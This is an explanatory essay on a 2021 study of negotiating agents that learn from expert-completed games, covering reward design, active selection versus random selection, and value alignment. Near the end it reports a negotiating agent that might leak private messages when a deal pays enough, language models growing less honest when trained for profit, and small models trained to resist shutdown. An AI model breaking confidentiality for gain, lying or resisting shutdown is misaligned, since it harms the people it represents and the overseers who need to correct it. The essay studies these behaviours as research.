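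Earlier results from He and colleagues show that a larger point lead can be a worse result for the client. In their tests with people on the same game, an agent trained by plain reinforcement learning over dialogue acts averaged 3.3 points and its human partners 2.3. An agent trained only to imitate people averaged 5.2 points and its partners 5.0. The reinforcement learner had the larger lead, 1.0 against 0.2, but earned almost 2 points less per negotiation. The four measures in the 2021 study do not include the agent's own average score, which would have shown whether a larger lead also meant more points for the client.

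### Why people outscored even the expert

The expert also did worse than its human partners, although it had been trained on the full dataset. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people are, on average, more aggressive than the recorded negotiations suggest, which they see as another bias in crowd-worker data.

The expert may also have been an imperfect copy of the people in its data. When two players from the same population bargain, neither side leads on average, so an exact copy of a typical player should have a point lead near zero. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues' imitation agent, which also learned from the full dataset, averaged 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. Players in the original data averaged 6.0, about the same as those people. This suggests that the agent trailed more because it negotiated worse than a person would have than because its opponents were unusually tough.

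Either explanation limits what the targeted method could achieve in this experiment. People could beat the expert from which the partner learned to refuse bad offers.

### What the participants thought of the agents

After each negotiation, participants rated the agent on nine five-point scales and answered one open question. The published ratings compare the targeted, plain reinforcement learning and interleaved agents.

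Participants rated the targeted and interleaved agents as the fairest and most effective, and would prefer them as their representatives in a similar negotiation. Both agents led by fewer points than the plain reinforcement learner. Kwon and colleagues call this a discrepancy between how effective an agent seems and how well it scores.

The participants' position in the game may partly explain this result. They judged each agent as its opponent, without knowing its values. An agent that quickly accepts terms that suit the participant can seem fair and competent even if it has given away valuable items. To answer the question about representation, participants had to imagine the agent on their own side, but they had only bargained against it.

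Two of the participants' ratings did not match the measurements well. Participants rated the targeted agent the biggest pushover of the three, although it had a better point lead than the interleaved agent. They also rated it the least novel, although its measured novelty was the highest.

The pushover rating could reflect the agent giving up items it valued little, such as the hats in the example game. A partner who receives all three hats may mistake this good trade for weakness. The study did not test this explanation, and the agent may really have given in too easily in some games.

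The novelty ratings are easier to understand because the formula measures how poorly a network predicts a move, while people compare the agent with other people they have bargained with. A counter-offer that is ordinary among people can score as novel if it is rare in a small dataset. This mismatch weakens any claim that the agent found strategies new to people.

### Starting from no data at all

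In another experiment, the learner and its partner began with random weights rather than weights trained on recorded negotiations. Plain reinforcement learning barely changed the learner on any of the four measures. Its point lead stayed negative because its proposals favoured its partner, which readily accepted them. This raised the learner's agreement rate and its Pareto-optimal share, since even giving away the whole pile can be Pareto-optimal.

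With targeted data acquisition, the learner learned to make more advantageous proposals. Its negotiations also became longer, averaging 12 turns compared with 5.9 for plain reinforcement learning.

A partner with random weights makes replies that have little to do with the offers it receives, so the learner's score is a poor guide to which moves were good. The targeted method replaces this partner with one trained on the expert's games.

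"No data" therefore describes only the start of training. If each of the five epochs added 500 completed negotiations, the partner had 2,500 by the end, or 43% as many as the 5,808 conversations in the original dataset. The experiment shows that an expert can supply the missing data during training, but it is weaker evidence of how the method would compare with reinforcement learning given the same amount of information.

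### Changing the frequency of supervised updates

Interleaved training can be almost the same as supervised learning or almost the same as reinforcement learning, depending on how often the agent trains on the recorded conversations. So Kwon and colleagues tested whether any schedule could match the targeted agent. They added a round of supervised learning after every 1, 2, 4, 8 or 4,085 negotiations, out of 4,086 in total.

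The targeted agent had a higher point lead than almost all of these versions. It made Pareto-optimal deals more often than some of them and reached agreement more often than some. Those that beat it on Pareto-optimality had poor point leads, and no schedule was clearly better at combining the two.

However, there is a large gap between the schedules. A supervised round after every 8 negotiations means about 510 rounds, compared with just one if it happens after 4,085. Supervised and reinforcement learning were roughly at the two ends of the range of results, so a compromise would probably lie between those schedules. Updating after every 50 or 500 negotiations might have brought the results closer to the targeted agent's.

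Kwon and colleagues take the result as evidence that acquiring new data is extremely important for combining a high lead with efficient deals. The targeted agent was again the most novel, but it was also the only one whose partner had learned from the expert, so the comparison cannot show whether novelty itself caused the improvement.

### A bonus for Pareto-optimal deals

A designer who wants efficient deals could also reward them directly. Kwon and colleagues tried this by adding a bonus p to the reinforcement learning reward:

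R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) × ((r + p) − μ)

The bonus is 1 if the deal is Pareto-optimal and 0 otherwise. A second version divides the score r by 10, so the bonus counts as much as the highest possible score. The table shows both versions for the example game, before discounting and subtracting the running average.

| Result | Pareto-optimal | Score only | Score + bonus | Score/10 + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
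| 10-0 | yes | 10 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 7-6 | yes | 7 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 7-3 | no | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0-10 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| no deal | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus improved the agreement rate, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. Kwon and colleagues suggest that an all-or-nothing bonus is hard to learn from, because the learner gets no credit for coming close.

The table also shows that taking the whole pile is Pareto-optimal in this game, so the bonus does not discourage the demand that a badgering agent makes. It does make failing to agree worse for the learner. If the learner can either accept a guaranteed 7-6 or demand everything and risk getting nothing, then without the bonus, demanding everything scores higher on average when it succeeds more than 70% of the time. With the bonus, it has to succeed more than 73% of the time, and in the second version more than 85%. These higher thresholds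 are consistent with the improvement in agreement, but the bonus gives the learner little help in finding trades.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might produce better results, but they argue that designing a reward is difficult and consulting an expert is more straightforward. They tested only two versions of one bonus, which is thin evidence for so general a claim, especially since other designs already existed. In 2018, He He and colleagues had rewarded equal outcomes. Their dialogue-act agent reached agreement with people 77% of the time, up from 38% with a selfish reward. But it averaged only 4.2 points to its partners' 5.4, so it was hardly a success for the person it represented.

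Later work found more promising options. Chawla and colleagues kept the selfish reward and changed the practice partner, which raised the combined score of agent and person from 10.28 to 12.09 without expert answers. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, made the reward easier to specify. A user labels three example negotiations by whether the agent shows a desired style, and briefly explains each label. The language model GPT-3 then evaluates every practice negotiation, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its behaviour fits the style and 0 otherwise.

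They tested four styles in the same bargaining game, again with a fixed partner:

| Style | Definition | Point lead | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| versatile | never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 98% |
| push-over | scores less than the partner | −2.95 | 100% |
| competitive | scores more than the partner | 2.92 | 88% |
| stubborn | keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 82% |

The versatile style comes closest to the problem of 2021, because its reward directly penalises badgering. The agent almost always reached a deal and did about as well as its partner, even though no expert had completed any games. These results come from simulation. They do not include Pareto-optimality, so they do not show that the deals were efficient.

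In a pilot study, ten users chose a style for their own agent. They rated how well agents matched that style, giving 3.72 out of 5 to agents trained for it and 1.56 to agents trained for the opposite style. Four users wanted an accommodating style such as "polite" or "compromising", four wanted a tougher one such as "stubborn" or "ambitious", and two chose "versatile". The 2021 study sought a single balance between self-interest and compromise, which would not have suited all of them.

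### What the expert knew and the other agents did not

The most serious problem with the 2021 comparison is that the agents had unequal access to information. The expert's answers gave the targeted agent's partner some knowledge of the full dataset, while the other agents had only the low-diversity dataset. The targeted agent's better balance may therefore come from better data, regardless of how the researchers delivered it.

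Kwon and colleagues reply that a developer may not have the full dataset in practice. This is a good reason not to train the targeted agent on it, but it does not make the comparison equal. For example, they could have given the interleaved agent the same completed negotiations for its supervised updates while leaving its partner unchanged.

They also did not train a learner by reinforcement learning directly against the expert. The expert was a neural network, so it could have played every practice game. This would not replace the targeted method in practice, because a human expert could not play 4,086 games in a round. But that comparison would show whether completing 500 selected games works as well as having a better partner throughout.

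Other studies suggest different answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learner practised against a frozen partner that, much like the 2021 expert, had learned from the full human data. It closed only 38% of its negotiations with people, while the agent that imitated people closed 67%. Direct practice against the 2021 expert might therefore have produced another badgering agent. But when Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter language model against a stronger model instead of a frozen copy of itself, its agreement rate with that stronger model rose from 59.6% to 86.4%.

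Wang and colleagues' results also show the benefit of practising against the opponent used in the test. The difference was smaller against GLM-5.2, which neither version had met in training: 79.4% for the model trained against its own copy and 88.4% for the one trained against the stronger model. The targeted agent in the 2021 simulation may have had a milder form of this advantage, because it practised with a partner that was learning to imitate the expert, and the researchers then tested all the agents against that expert.

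### Which doubts the human study eases

The human study best answers the doubt about the test opponent, because it shows that the targeted agent's advantages did not come only from knowing the expert's habits. None of the agents had practised with a partner that imitated the participants, but the targeted agent still had a larger lead than the interleaved agent and made more efficient deals than the plain reinforcement learner.

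Recent evidence about simulated people is another reason to give this study more weight than the simulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Models with greater general ability were not reliably more realistic.

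An overly agreeable simulated partner is a danger in both customer service and bargaining, although the tasks differ and the 2021 expert was a much smaller network.

The targeted agent still had an information advantage in the tests with people, because the agents had the same training as before. These tests also did not evaluate the reward designs, since no agent with a Pareto bonus took part. Separating the value of the expert's knowledge from the value of choosing the right games would require comparing the results when the same expert completes the most novel negotiations with the results when that expert completes randomly chosen ones.

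## Whether chosen situations teach more than random ones

An expert's games could help the partner no matter how they were chosen, so a selection rule is useful only if the 500 most novel negotiations help the partner more than 500 random ones. Kwon and colleagues tested this in an appendix and found that the answer depended on the data their agents started with.

### Two opposite results from 2021

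The first test compared the likelihood, entropy and margin rules with random selection. The expert completed 500 negotiations under each rule. The agents began with random weights, which made the effect of the new data easier to measure. Kwon and colleagues ran the test with 10 random seeds, half as many as in their main experiments. The likelihood rule produced the highest point lead and the most novel play, so they used it everywhere else.

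A network with random weights assigns likelihoods that don't reflect how experts play. The likelihood rule could therefore distinguish the learner's unusual moves from its ordinary ones only after the partner had trained on some expert games, so the rule's advantage probably came from later rounds.

The second test raised the low-diversity dataset's limit on distinct acts from 50% to 65% and then 78%. This let in more varied conversations, which brought the starting policies closer to the expert. Random selection did better than the likelihood rule at both new limits.

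Kwon and colleagues do not describe a run with random selection on the 50% dataset. Their main results therefore show the combined effect of the expert's games and the likelihood rule, but not how much the rule contributed.

### What the point leads can and cannot explain

Kwon and colleagues suggest that once the agents resemble the expert, a move that still looks surprising is more likely to be a poor one, so the likelihood rule picks games that are less likely to end in Pareto-optimal deals. As evidence, they give the learner's average point lead in the games that the expert completed during the first epoch, which was −2.24 for the 50% dataset, −1.12 for the 65% dataset and −0.94 for the 78% dataset. They take this to mean that more of the selected games are less Pareto-optimal when the starting data are better.

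The figures do not support that conclusion, because a deal's efficiency cannot be judged from the point lead. In the example game with 1 book, 3 hats and 1 ball, a 4-9 deal is Pareto-optimal but leaves the learner 5 points behind, while a 4-5 deal is wasteful but leaves it only 1 point behind. The average lead can therefore move towards zero whether the share of efficient deals rises, falls or stays the same.

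The change in the point lead also has simpler explanations. The average lead in the datasets rises with their diversity, while their Pareto-optimality stays about the same, so a learner that starts from more diverse data may just bargain harder. More failed negotiations would also bring the average lead closer to zero, as in the tests with people.

All three figures also describe games chosen by the likelihood rule. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to compare the Pareto-optimal share of those games with the share in a random batch from the same dataset.

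The explanation may still be right, but another is also possible. A partner that already bargains competently may need examples that resemble the games it will play, and a random batch provides them. A batch of the 500 strangest games shifts its training data towards situations that rarely occur. Random selection would then work better even if the strange games were no less efficient.

### Examples that a model cannot learn

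*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods, including entropy and BALD, on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, none of the methods reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question over repeated passes. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence started low and stayed low. The active learning methods chose many of these questions early and turned to easier ones only as they ran out. Random selection picked the low-confidence questions only in proportion to their number.

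Karamcheti and colleagues call these questions "collective outliers" because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. Some required reading a word in the picture, which the model could not do. Some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car stands for. Others, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things, had more than one correct answer. The model stayed uncertain about these questions no matter how many answers it received, so an uncertainty rule kept choosing more like them.

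Removing the outliers supported this diagnosis. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed only a third to half as many examples as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%. Identifying the outliers required the answers to every question in the pool, so this method helps diagnose the problem but isn't a ready-made solution.

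In the 2021 negotiation experiments, the partner could probably learn from the selected games, because it had the same information as the simulated expert and so could in principle learn to copy it. Human experts might disagree with one another, and an entropy rule would keep sending them the positions they disagreed on.

### Random selection with modern language models

Language models start with far more knowledge than the networks of 2021, which could leave a selection rule less to add. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. The selection rule took the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers that the model scored furthest apart. The models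 had up to 7 billion parameters, and other models served as judges.

Choosing pairs this way gave little or no improvement over random pairs in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The researchers think random pairs are already informative because they come from the model's current behaviour and the model needs only small corrections.

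The same reasoning applies to a negotiating agent that badgers its partner. A random batch of 500 out of 4,086 practice games contains about 12% of the games of any kind. If the agent badgers its partner in 1,600 games, the expert sees nearly 200 of them without any selection rule. If a damaging move occurs in only 40 games, a random batch contains about 5 of them, while a rule that detects the move could send the expert all 40.

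The clearest benefit of selection in the DPO study was stability. When the smallest Gemma model was trained for harmlessness, random selection sometimes made its general ability collapse. Averaged over runs, its scores on standard tests fell by 9.55 points with one judge and 12.35 with another. With the selection rule, they changed by +0.06 and −0.39. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. The study tested only one selection rule, so a different rule might do better.

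*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a similar result when detecting hate speech on TikTok. The study compared four selection strategies using labels from people and from language models, and none reliably beat random selection. Entropy had a small but fairly consistent lead. A selection rule can therefore help slightly without saving enough labels to matter.

### Asking where a decision changes the result

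Novelty and uncertainty don't measure whether a different move would have led to a different result. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) considers this when choosing questions for experts. A language-model agent attempts each training task eight times. SynAct then finds points where the agent reached the same situation in different attempts but took different actions, and checks whether those actions led to different endings.

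The score is the mutual information between the action and the ending:

score = H(O) − Σₐ (nₐ / N) H(O | a)

O is the ending, and H(O) is the entropy of the endings over all N attempts counted at that point. nₐ is the number of attempts that took action a, and H(O | a) is the entropy of their endings. The score is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the ending. Logarithms are base 2, so the score is in bits, and two equally likely endings have an entropy of 1 bit.

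Suppose eight practice games reach the same counter-offer. The learner insists on its own division in four and offers to give up the hats in the other four. The table shows three ways the games could end.

| Endings after insisting | Endings after giving up the hats | Action entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| four 7-6 deals | four 7-6 deals | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| four deadlocks | four 7-6 deals | 1 bit | 1 bit |
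| two deadlocks, two 7-6 deals | two 7-6 deals, two 8-4 deals | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

In the top row, every game ends the same way, so H(O) is 0 and the action has no uncertainty to reduce. In the middle row, H(O) is 1 bit, and knowing the action removes all of it. In the bottom row, H(O) is 1.5 bits, and knowing the action reduces the uncertainty to 1 bit. Action entropy is the same in all three rows because the learner always splits its choices evenly. A rule based on action entropy would therefore use as much expert time on a choice that made no difference as on one that decided the game.

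The score can be computed without knowing the right answer. If all eight attempts fail, a rule based only on success or failure cannot tell them apart, but SynAct can still distinguish between different wrong endings.

But eight attempts are a small sample. Liu and colleagues count an action only if at least two attempts took it. An action that the agent takes half the time has a 96.5% chance of passing this test, but one that it takes a tenth of the time has only an 18.7% chance, so SynAct would miss many of the rare moves that the 2021 likelihood rule was designed to find. Even when two actions have no effect on which of two endings occurs, the average score is 0.124 bits by chance, so the method ranks decisions instead of treating every positive score as meaningful.

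A high score does not prove that the action caused the ending, since something else may have influenced both. How SynAct records endings adds to this problem. Liu and colleagues warn that the ending must not simply repeat the action, but they identify endings from the agent's commands, such as its last database query. If two attempts differ only in that query, their endings differ by definition.

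### What SynAct's choices added

SynAct sends the expert the highest-scoring decisions, one from each task, together. The expert writes two to four lines of general advice and describes the mistake that the advice should prevent. The agent's weights do not change. In tests, the agent first attempts a task without the advice, and gets a second attempt with the advice only if its failure seems to match the described mistake.

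The expert was another language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person could read the evidence for one round in minutes, based on an example of about 27,000 characters. They did not test whether a person would write advice as useful as the model's.

An early experiment compared four selection rules, giving each the same attempts, expert and budget. It tested four agent models on two kinds of task, writing database queries and crafting items in a text game. Selecting by SynAct's score raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points over the unaided agent, compared with 8.2 for random selection, 6.9 for success-based selection and 6.8 for action entropy. The success-based average excludes one of the eight combinations of model and task type because no task in it had both a successful and a failed attempt, which left the rule nothing to select.

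Even in this favourable test, asking about random decisions produced about two thirds of SynAct's gain. Entropy did worse than random selection, perhaps because it selected questions about differences that did not affect the result.

The advantage then disappeared in a broader test of the final procedure, which covered four kinds of task and 16 combinations of task and model. One round of advice raised accuracy by 6.6 to 7.6 points, depending on the rule, and these differences were too small to tell which of the four rules was better. Liu and colleagues explain that when one kind of mistake dominates, any of the rules will find examples of it. On the database tasks, the expert wrote the same advice whichever rule had chosen the evidence.

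They argue that selection matters more when the expert helps with one task at a time, because evidence from other tasks can't then make up for a badly chosen question. They compared two selection rules, SynAct and action entropy, on the same set of customer-service tasks, using each rule to choose the decision on which the expert would advise. Across three agent models, SynAct's choices led to a solution in 24 of 138 cases, compared with 14 for action entropy.

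But customer service was a favourable case. Consulting the expert where SynAct's score was highest gave better accuracy than using action entropy in 7 of the 16 combinations, worse in 8 and the same in 1. SynAct did better overall only when the agent also received the advice written during training. The experiments provide good evidence for asking an expert, but weaker evidence for any particular way of choosing the question.

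### Checking the errors that reach the learner

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measure how an answer affects training itself. Their agent learned to buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. To save time, it practised in a "world model", a language model that imitated the shop's pages and predicted whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. Some of these predictions were wrong. A check replayed the agent's recorded actions in the actual shop software and corrected any error. The method queries the shop software instead of an expert, but it also requires deciding which cases to check.

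The agent made eight attempts at each task, and training compared them with one another:

relative score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Reinforcement learning researchers call this relative score an "advantage", but it is unrelated to the point lead in the 2021 study. Training makes attempts with a positive relative score more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every relative score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

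Suppose the world model labels eight attempts as successes, but all eight failed. Correcting the labels doesn't change the relative scores, which are zero before and after. Now suppose it labels two attempts as successes and six as failures, and one of the successes is false. If the attempts are equally long, correcting that one label changes every score in the group. The false success drops from about +1.7 to −0.4, the real success rises from +1.7 to +2.6, and the six failures rise from −0.6 to −0.4.

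Mao and colleagues therefore rank groups of attempts by how much a check is likely to change the relative scores. A simple classifier uses the words in each recorded attempt to estimate the chance that the attempt really succeeded. The method draws 128 possible sets of correct labels from these estimates and averages the resulting score changes. In the main tests, it checked the top 4 of every 16 groups.

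In three training runs from scratch, this rule reached an average success rate of 64.9% on a set of 500 tasks. Random checks reached 61.9%, and checking the groups with the most likely errors reached 60.0%. An entropy rule, tested in one run, reached 57.2%, compared with 62.0% for random checks in the same run. Finding uncertain or wrong labels therefore helped less than finding the ones that mattered.

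The results were less consistent when the researchers continued training an agent that had already practised in the world model. The table shows success rates on 200 tasks, with one training run for each entry.

| Share of groups checked | Random checks | Most likely errors | Largest expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | **62.0%** | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 25% | 53.5% | 59.5% | **61.0%** |
| 50% | 58.5% | **62.5%** | 60.5% |

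Random checking won at the smallest budget, 12.5%, and the winner at each budget was the same on the larger set of 500 tasks. But random checking did much worse when the budget doubled to 25%, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs. That variation could account for random checking's win at 12.5%, and it also makes the new rule's 7.5-point lead at 25% less convincing.

The researchers had also reserved 500 tasks for one comparison planned in advance, in which they processed the rewards differently. Their rule succeeded on 332 tasks, and random checks succeeded on 322. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time.

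### When choosing pays

Choosing situations can help most when useful ones are rare and the expert can answer only a few questions. In tests on general-knowledge questions with *ATGen* (2025), a framework for active learning in text generation, random selection needed labels for over 12% of the data to match what active learning achieved with 4%. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), active learning helped most with a budget of 150 examples. Random selection caught up as the budget grew, because a large random sample covers most kinds of document. The WebShop result at 12.5% suggests that a small budget alone doesn't guarantee that choosing will help.

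A selection rule also has to beat random selection that guarantees some variety. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) included a control that drew examples at random from separate groups. In one evaluation, this control matched or beat the paper's proposed algorithm. A similar control for a negotiating agent could draw games at random from each type of ending, such as deadlocks, lopsided deals and balanced deals.

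The work needed to select situations also matters. SynAct needs eight attempts at every task, and the WebShop classifier learned from 13,248 checked attempts, although a version trained on 1,024 also worked well. The 2021 likelihood rule takes much less work, because the partner's network only has to score games that the learner has already played. Even a small saving in human time could justify this scoring, provided the selected games are at least as useful as random ones.

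The evidence for the 2021 method favours choosing novel situations when the agents start with no knowledge of bargaining, and choosing at random when they start with fairly varied data. A rule that selects situations by their results might work better in both cases. It would skip an ordinary counter-offer with an odd label if the game ended the same way, and select a routine "agree" that lost the learner 6 points. Neither SynAct nor the WebShop method has been tried on bargaining, so a designer would benefit from having the expert complete some randomly chosen games in every batch and comparing what the partner learns from those with what it learns from the games the method selects.

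## Whether learning from experts' choices aligns an agent with human values

An expert's answers can change how an agent bargains. To conclude that they also align the agent with human values, one has to accept four further claims:

1. The experts' choices express the values that the agent should have.
2. The selection rule picks the situations in which those values are in doubt.
3. The learner takes on the values behind the choices as well as the behaviour.
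4. Experts are consistent enough over time, and agree enough with one another, for an agent to learn from them.

### Why ask people at all

Most people can recognise a bad deal even if they can't say what makes a deal good. Someone might refuse 2 points out of 10, accept 4 from a partner who has already given ground, and turn down the same 4 from a partner who has not. A formula would have to include all of these conditions. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues say the balance between self-interest and compromise emerged from training with an expert, although the reward had no term for it. When they tried to write the balance into the reward, efficient deals became rarer. They hope that people can teach agents to reach outcomes that designers struggle to specify.

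Experts also answer about situations that have already come up, while the designer of a reward has to decide in advance what counts as good in every situation the agent will face. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found unpredictability among the main worries, since nobody can foresee all the situations an autonomous agent will get into. The review defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. Repeated rounds of questions and retraining fit that definition better than a reward fixed at the start.

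### Pareto-optimal deals and fair deals

The 2021 study measured compromise mainly by Pareto-optimality, which is a standard of efficiency. One common standard of fairness is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a way to pick a single deal from many efficient ones:

N = (x − x₀) × (y − y₀)

Here x and y are the two sides' scores, and x₀ and y₀ are what they would get without a deal. In this game x₀ and y₀ are both zero, so N is the product of the two scores, which is low whenever either side gets little. The table shows N for eight of the 16 divisions of 1 book, 3 hats and 1 ball, with the learner's score first.

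| Division | Pareto-optimal | Learner's lead | Joint score | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-0 | yes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 9-2 | yes | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| 8-4 | yes | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 7-6 | yes | 1 | **13** | **42** |
| 6-5 | no | 1 | 11 | 30 |
| 5-7 | yes | −2 | 12 | 35 |
| 4-9 | yes | −5 | **13** | 36 |
| 0-10 | yes | −10 | 10 | 0 |

Of these divisions, Pareto-optimality excludes only 6-5. The 7-6 and 4-9 divisions have the highest joint score, and 7-6 has the higher Nash product of the two. But 6-5 has a higher Nash product than 9-2, which is Pareto-optimal. An agent that moved from 6-5 to 9-2 would do better on both of the study's main measures, while its partner's score would fall from 5 to 2.

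In the printed game with these items, the targeted agent finished at 9-2. The interleaved agent opened the same game by offering all three hats, and its partner accepted at once, for 7-6. Two printed games against people favour the targeted agent. In one, it accepted a person's proposal and finished at 8-10, while the plain reinforcement learner finished at 4-0 and the interleaved agent failed to reach a deal. In the other, it finished at 8-6, compared with 10-4 for the plain reinforcement learner. But it could have reached 8-8 by giving up a hat that was worth nothing to it and 2 points to the person. These games are illustrations and do not show how often each agent was fair.

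### Whose values the answers express

A client may want a 10-0 outcome from the agent, while the other side would prefer 0-10. A deal can also affect people outside the negotiation. If two manufacturers use agents to divide a market between them, both may gain while their customers pay more. That deal could be Pareto-optimal for the manufacturers and have a high Nash product.

The expert in the 2021 paper bargains on the partner's behalf, so its answers show what a self-interested opponent will accept rather than what the deal should be. Any fairness has to come from the bargaining, so it depends on how well each side negotiates.

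A designer could instead ask someone with no stake in the deal, but would then have to decide whom to ask. The definition by McKinlay and colleagues includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups, and choosing the experts is part of that balancing.

The same choice can also fit several values. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes this point about the human comparisons used to train language models, which people may make for unrelated or even conflicting reasons. For example, an expert in the partner's role might choose 7-6 over 8-4. Self-interest, joint score and the Nash product all favour that choice, so it does not show which of them the expert cares about. A choice between 7-6 and 4-9 would reveal more, because self-interest favours 4-9, the Nash product favours 7-6, and the joint scores are equal.

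Some values do not show up in single choices. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study preferences about whole decision rules, such as a wish that a rule treat people equally or avoid harming one group disproportionately. What such a preference requires in one case depends on what the rule does in other cases. They show that questions about one case at a time cannot detect the most strongly interdependent preferences, even when the researcher knows they may exist. For example, a negotiating agent might make 7-6 deals with confident partners and 8-4 deals with hesitant ones. An expert who saw one game at a time might accept every deal and miss the unequal treatment.

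### Values at stake in ordinary moves

The alignment argument works only if the surprising games that the likelihood rule picks are also the ones in which it is unclear what the agent ought to do. But the rule tends to miss faults that are common in the data, such as giving in too quickly. It could miss deception in the same way. If many recorded players had pretended to want worthless items, the network would assign such bluffs a high likelihood, and the rule would be unlikely to pick games that contain them.

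Random audits are one remedy, though they are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a designer reserves 50 of the 500 places in a batch for games drawn at random. A fault that occurs in 5% of games would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of appearing in the sample at least once. A fault that occurs in 0.5% of games would have only a 22% chance.

An audit also requires someone who can recognise the fault. The simulated expert might not, because it would probably share many of the crowd-workers' habits. A human expert playing the partner would not know the learner's values, so they could not tell whether a deal was wasteful or a demand was a bluff. An auditor would need to know both sides' values and judge the whole game instead of taking over partway through. A designer could arrange this in simulation.

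The selection rule could also directly target choices where different plausible values would lead to different answers, such as the choice between 7-6 and 4-9. The learner would then need some representation of those values, which the 2021 agents did not have.

### How the agent would treat a pushover

On the indirect route, the expert only changes which moves earn the learner points. In the earlier example, restraint became the better strategy once the retrained partner gave in less often, but the learner still gave no weight to the partner's points.

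Kwon and colleagues did not test the trained agent against a partner that accepts each demand with a probability of 60%. Such a test would help to show whether the agent had learned more than that restraint pays. Against this partner, demanding everything up to five times would earn an average of 9.9 points. A person who cared about a fair division might still offer 7-6, but an agent that had only learned that restraint pays would have no reason to.

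The result would depend on whether the agent was still learning. If its weights were frozen, it would keep the habits it had formed against a tougher partner, some of which might look generous. If training continued, the reward would gradually lead it to make larger demands again. This matters because Kwon and colleagues want their agents to keep learning after the first round of training. The test should also have people play the learner's role, since some of them would also take everything from a partner who gives in easily.

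Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that reward can teach an agent a norm only as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. The agent follows the norm as long as the penalty is larger. Their example is an email agent that negotiates for someone and must not reveal private messages. A person who holds this norm would not see a stalled deal as a reason to reveal a message, but for an agent that learned the norm through reward, a valuable enough deal can outweigh the penalty. The language models that became less honest when trained for profit are a simpler case, because their reward included no penalty for lying.

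There is some evidence that rewarding good behaviour in some cases can improve it in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in language models improved their behaviour in other domains and under adversarial prompts. The negotiating agent might still behave badly for a large enough gain, and a counterpart who concedes easily would offer one.

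### Copying acts and inferring aims

The direct route also uses supervised learning to train the learner on the expert's games. Baum and colleagues exempt supervised learning from their argument about penalties because it assigns no penalty to breaking a norm. However, the learner copies the expert's actions, and the same actions can serve different aims.

Suppose an expert gives up the hats first in every game the learner sees, and the hats are always the expert's least valuable items. A learner that copies the expert's actions may just learn to give up hats. Another learner might look for a goal that explains the choices, such as keeping the most valuable items, and then work out what that goal requires when the hats are valuable. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward. It can carry over to new situations better than copying,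 but only if the inferred goal is right. In this example it could be wrong, because an expert who wanted to please a partner who liked hats would also give them up.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that models trained on the same examples can generalise differently. Anthropic first trained two models on different synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. Anthropic then trained both models on the same examples of cheese preferences, and each model generalised in line with the value in its own documents.

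Explanations may therefore help. In other work, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough to train its Claude models, but that teaching the models to explain why some actions were better than others worked well. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested a similar idea on small language models with three behaviours: putting answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Training on the reason for a behaviour made it transfer better than training on examples alone.

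An expert who completes a negotiation for a language-model agent could also explain in a sentence why they accepted or refused. The 2021 agents could not have used that explanation, because they processed only dialogue acts and point values. They could learn a pattern of offers from the expert, but not the reasons for it.

### How often people change their answers

People are less consistent than the simulated expert, and some of the best evidence for this comes from moral choices in medicine. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The 30 participants in one study and 82 in another answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up repeatedly.

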